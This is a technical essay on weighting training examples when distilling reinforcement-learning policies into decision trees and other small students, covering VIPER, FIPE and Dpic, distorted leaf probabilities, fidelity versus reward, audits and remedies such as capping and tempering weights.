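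Suppose action a brings a benefit of 1 and b a benefit of 2, and the teacher still chooses a 70% of the time and b 30%. If we weight examples only by benefit, a gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and b gets 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so a student that must choose one action picks a. If we also divide each weight by the probability that the teacher chose that action, the totals become 1 and 2, and the student picks b. Zadrozny proves that the total weight of the examples a classifier matches, divided by the number of all examples, is an estimate of its expected benefit that is correct on average. The student therefore maximises benefit and copies the teacher only where the teacher chose the best action.

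In a simulated marketing problem, two rules for assigning offers to customers produced average benefits of 103.0 and 96.1. The best students trained on records of those assignments reached 112.5 and 112.7, out of a possible 116.0, so which rule produced the records made little difference to the best students' results.

This requires the teacher to try every action sometimes. It also produces extreme weights, because an action taken 1% of the time has its benefit multiplied by 100. In sequential tasks, b would have to be the whole future reward, which is much noisier than the result of one mailing.

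### Probabilities in a small tree

When a student can't learn what to do in each state separately, even a weight that depends only on the state changes what it learns. The student becomes more accurate in rare states where a wrong action does more harm, and less accurate in common states where it does less.

Suppose one leaf of a tree contains the 90 "left" examples, each with a weight of 1, and the 10 "right" examples, each with a weight of 20. Tree programs usually report the shares of the labels in a leaf as probabilities. Without weights, the probability of "right" is 10/100 = 0.10. With weights, it is 200/290 = 0.69. The weighted value is a share of the total cost at stake, so reading it as a frequency would greatly overstate how often the teacher goes right, which is still only 10% of these states.

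We can recover the frequency if we know the average weight of each label in the leaf. Let q be the weighted probability of "right", and let u and v be the average weights of the "right" and "left" examples. Then

p = (q/u) / (q/u + (1 − q)/v).

With q = 0.69, u = 20 and v = 1, this gives p = 0.10.

The averages must come from the leaf itself. Suppose another leaf also has 90 "left" examples of weight 1 and 10 "right" examples, but its "right" examples have weight 2. Across both leaves, the average weight of a "right" example is 11. Using 11 in the formula gives 17% for the original leaf and 2% for the new one, but the correct answer is 10% for both.

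For a tree, it is simpler to pass the original, unweighted examples through the finished tree and count the labels in each leaf. This requires keeping the original dataset, because resampling may drop many low-weight examples and all those with zero weight. If the dataset contains states from the student's runs, fresh runs of the teacher are better, because counts from a mixed dataset don't measure how often the teacher takes each action.

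A neural network has no leaves to count, but if we know the weight of every action in a state, we can recover the original probabilities by dividing the network's probabilities by the weights and rescaling them to sum to 1. This turns 0.37 and 0.63 back into 0.7 and 0.3 if the network learned the weighted probabilities accurately.

*Learning to Fold* (2026) describes the winning entry in the online round of a robot garment-folding competition. The entry corrects the distortion during training. Its network chooses actions and also predicts facts such as the type of garment and whether the attempt will succeed. The sampler draws each video frame with probability proportional to exp(A), with A limited to between −2 and 2, so the best frames come up about 55 times as often as the worst. This bias is intended for the action loss, but the program removes it from the other predictions by dividing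 each frame's loss by its sampling probability (and by the length of its episode). This adds noise, because a rarely drawn frame has a large influence when it does appear.

None of these corrections restores the structure of a small tree. If weighting has caused the tree to use its splits on critical states, recounting gives the right average for a large leaf of routine states, but the tree still makes the same prediction for all of them.

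### Control, prediction and audits

Whether the distortion matters depends on how the student will be used. If a tree replaces the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended, it doesn't need to resemble the network, because a safety proof applies to the tree itself and the tree's rules explain its own actions exactly. In this case, weighting just helps a small model earn more reward.

Weighting doesn't always raise the reward, though. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary trees with trees grown on VIPER's resampled data, using only states from the teacher's runs. They tested three simple control tasks and six tree sizes, with ten runs each. The resampled trees had a higher average return in 3 of the 18 settings, a lower one in 13 and the same in 2. This is one of the few comparisons in which the weight is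 the main difference between the two students. It leaves out the states VIPER would collect from the student's own runs, where the weight may be more useful, but it is still evidence against assuming that weighting helps a controller.

Weighting can do more harm when the model is meant to predict people. Suppose a traffic simulator uses a tree to imitate drivers, and the weighting treats a missed hard brake as a serious error. If drivers brake hard in 10% of the situations in one leaf, the weighted tree might make simulated drivers brake hard in 69% of them. Engineers would then test a road or a vehicle in traffic that brakes hard far more often than real traffic does.

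A tree can also mislead when it is used to explain a network that still makes the decisions. In the left-right-down task, the best student with a single leaf earns almost the full reward by always going right, but it describes the teacher incorrectly, because the teacher goes left at every position this student passes through. Replacing the weight with a full cost vector doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because always going right has the lowest true cost.

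An audit can also miss the teacher's mistakes when the weights come from the teacher's own Q-values. Suppose the teacher drives towards an obstacle it has failed to recognise. Its Q-values are 100 for the chosen action and 99 for the alternative, but the true values are 0 and 99. The teacher's Q-values differ by only 1, so the state's weight is 1, and resampling draws it one-fiftieth as often as a state with a weight of 50. An auditor would most want to find this mistake, but a small weighted tree is unlikely to use a split to reproduce it.

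A critic trained separately on the true rewards could help with an audit, but only if we use it to weight states. States with a large gap between the critic's Q-values would get more weight, and the teacher's wrong action would remain the label. If we used the same critic to set advantage weights, the wrong action would get less weight, and the student would be less likely to reproduce the mistake. That would help when training a controller, but an audit needs the student to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

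These problems disappear when the student can match the teacher completely. In the 2024 study that introduced INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues copied a human expert's rule for fertilising maize into a six-leaf decision tree. The tree chose the same amount of fertiliser as the expert every time and earned the same reward.

Even near-perfect agreement with the teacher doesn't show which features the teacher uses. One of their Pong trees used the opponent's height in one of its six tests. The heights of the opponent and the ball are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so a tree could test either and almost always choose the same action. But the choice of feature matters a lot when the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. A fair audit therefore also needs unusual states, which the teacher's ordinary runs would not supply, even if reweighted.

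### Agreement and reward measured together

In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) measured agreement and reward for students that copy networks playing battles in the video game StarCraft II. They argue that VIPER favours reward at the expense of fidelity. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the reward when it compares candidate students. The table shows averages from ten training sessions with 20 test battles each.

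| Student | Agreement, 3 units | Wins, 3 units | Agreement, 8 units | Wins, 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

With three units, VIPER agreed with the teacher less often than DAgger did and won about as many battles. With eight units, it agreed as often as DAgger but almost never won. These results don't show VIPER gaining reward by giving up agreement with the teacher. Liu and colleagues also suggest that resampling discards too many examples of rare situations, which seems to explain the results better.

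FIPE's trees did better on both measures, but FIPE also keeps a ranked list of up to ten students and tests them against each other after every round. Some of its advantage may come from this selection rather than the penalty.

The battles with eight units also show that agreement with the teacher can be a poor guide to reward. The support vector machine and the DAgger tree agreed with their teacher equally often, but one won 79% of its battles and the other won 23%.

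Li, Yu and colleagues compared the states that students and teachers visit. They measured the distance between the two sets of states, which is close to 0 when the sets are alike. On Pong, with trees of limited size and three runs per method, VIPER's distance from its teacher was 0.34. Their own method, Dpic, evaluates splits by the advantages of all the actions and learned only from the teacher's runs. It earned a similar reward with a distance of 0.09.

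VIPER's states more likely differed so much from the teacher's because it collected the student's own states than because of the weights. A version of VIPER that used the same weights but only the teacher's runs stayed about as close to the teacher as Dpic did. But that version scored −7.6, compared with 21.0 for VIPER, so a student can visit much the same states as its teacher and still lose most of the points. In Pong, a hit and a miss may differ by only a few frames.

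### New states in the next round

When training alternates between fitting the student and running it, as in VIPER, the weights also affect which data the algorithm collects next. A student that learns to avoid serious errors will enter fewer dangerous states. Suppose a student trained without weights spends 10% of its steps in near-fall states, which have a weight of 20, and the rest in states with a weight of 1. If training with weights cut this to 5%, near-fall states would make up 51% of the total weight in the next batch instead of 69%. Successful weighting therefore partly reduces the emphasis on dangerous states in later batches. The change is gradual because old batches stay in the dataset.

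The student may also make more errors that have little consequence than before. In Pong, it might let the paddle wander while the ball is far away, and so collect states with paddle positions that the teacher never uses. Li, Yu and colleagues object that such states influence the structure of the tree even though the teacher might never encounter them.

This mostly helps a controller, which has to choose actions in the states it will actually reach. But if the student is meant to explain the teacher, splits used on those states are wasted. It also makes "agreement" ambiguous unless we know whose runs supplied the states.

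### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedies make the weights less extreme. We can mix weighted examples with uniformly drawn ones, cap the largest weights, or temper all the weights by raising them to a power below 1. The table shows the effect of each remedy on the leaf with 90 light and 10 heavy examples.

| Treatment of the weights | Probability of "right" | Leaf's action | Effective sample size |
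|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 10% | left | 100 |
| Full weights | 69% | right | 21 |
| Half weighted, half uniform | 39% | left | 51 |
| Capped at 5 | 36% | left | 58 |
| Square root | 33% | left | 63 |

All three remedies more than double the effective sample size, but they leave the probability far from 10%. They also switch the leaf back to "left", the higher-cost action. To keep "right", we would need a uniform share below 32%, a cap above 9 or a power above 0.73. A leaf has only one action, so a milder weight can't make it choose both the lower-cost action and the teacher's usual one.

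When half the draws are uniform, mixing guarantees that every example comes up at least half as often as it would without weights, even if its estimated weight is zero. Capping protects against a single badly estimated Q-value, but it gives all very dangerous states the same weight. In advantage weighting, capping also changes the target. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* caps its weights at 20 for stability, so all actions with an advantage above about 3β get the same weight. The theorem in *ALOE* (2026) that advantage weighting solves the constrained problem covers only uncapped weights.

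Tempering can keep most of the benefit when the student has more capacity than a single leaf. When Ciftci and colleagues raised the effective sample size from 45% to 72% of the data in cube stacking, SCRIM's success rate fell only from 91% to 87%, still well above uniform training. Tempering does add a setting that must be chosen through test runs.

Li, Yu and colleagues add a term to their advantage-based objective that penalises every disagreement with the teacher by a fixed amount, α. On cart-pole, this raised the average return of three-node trees from 17.8 to 175.7, the same return as ordinary imitation. With seven nodes, the combination reached 194.0, compared with 112.5 for advantages alone and 167.8 for imitation alone. They tried five values of α and chose the one with the best return, which favours the combination somewhat. In VIPER, the same penalty would add α to every criticality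 weight, since w(s) · g + α · g = (w(s) + α) · g. This has the same effect as mixing in uniform data.

Another option is to use the weighted tree to choose the action and store the unweighted label counts in each leaf. The leaf above would then select "right", and its counts would show that the teacher goes right in 10% of these states. This keeps the action with the lower expected loss and gives a probability that the weighting hasn't distorted, but the chosen action will sometimes differ from the most common one in the leaf's counts.

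Reporting unweighted agreement, weighted loss and return together takes little extra work, whatever the training method. Agreement is more informative when measured separately on the teacher's and student's runs, and for states with high and low weights, but it can't replace the return. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* proves that a student that disagrees with its teacher in a fraction ε of the teacher's states has a return at most 2Rε/(1 − γ)² below the teacher's, where R is the largest possible reward per step. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and 99% agreement, the bound is 200. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the best and worst possible returns also differ by 200, so the bound doesn't rule out even the largest possible loss.
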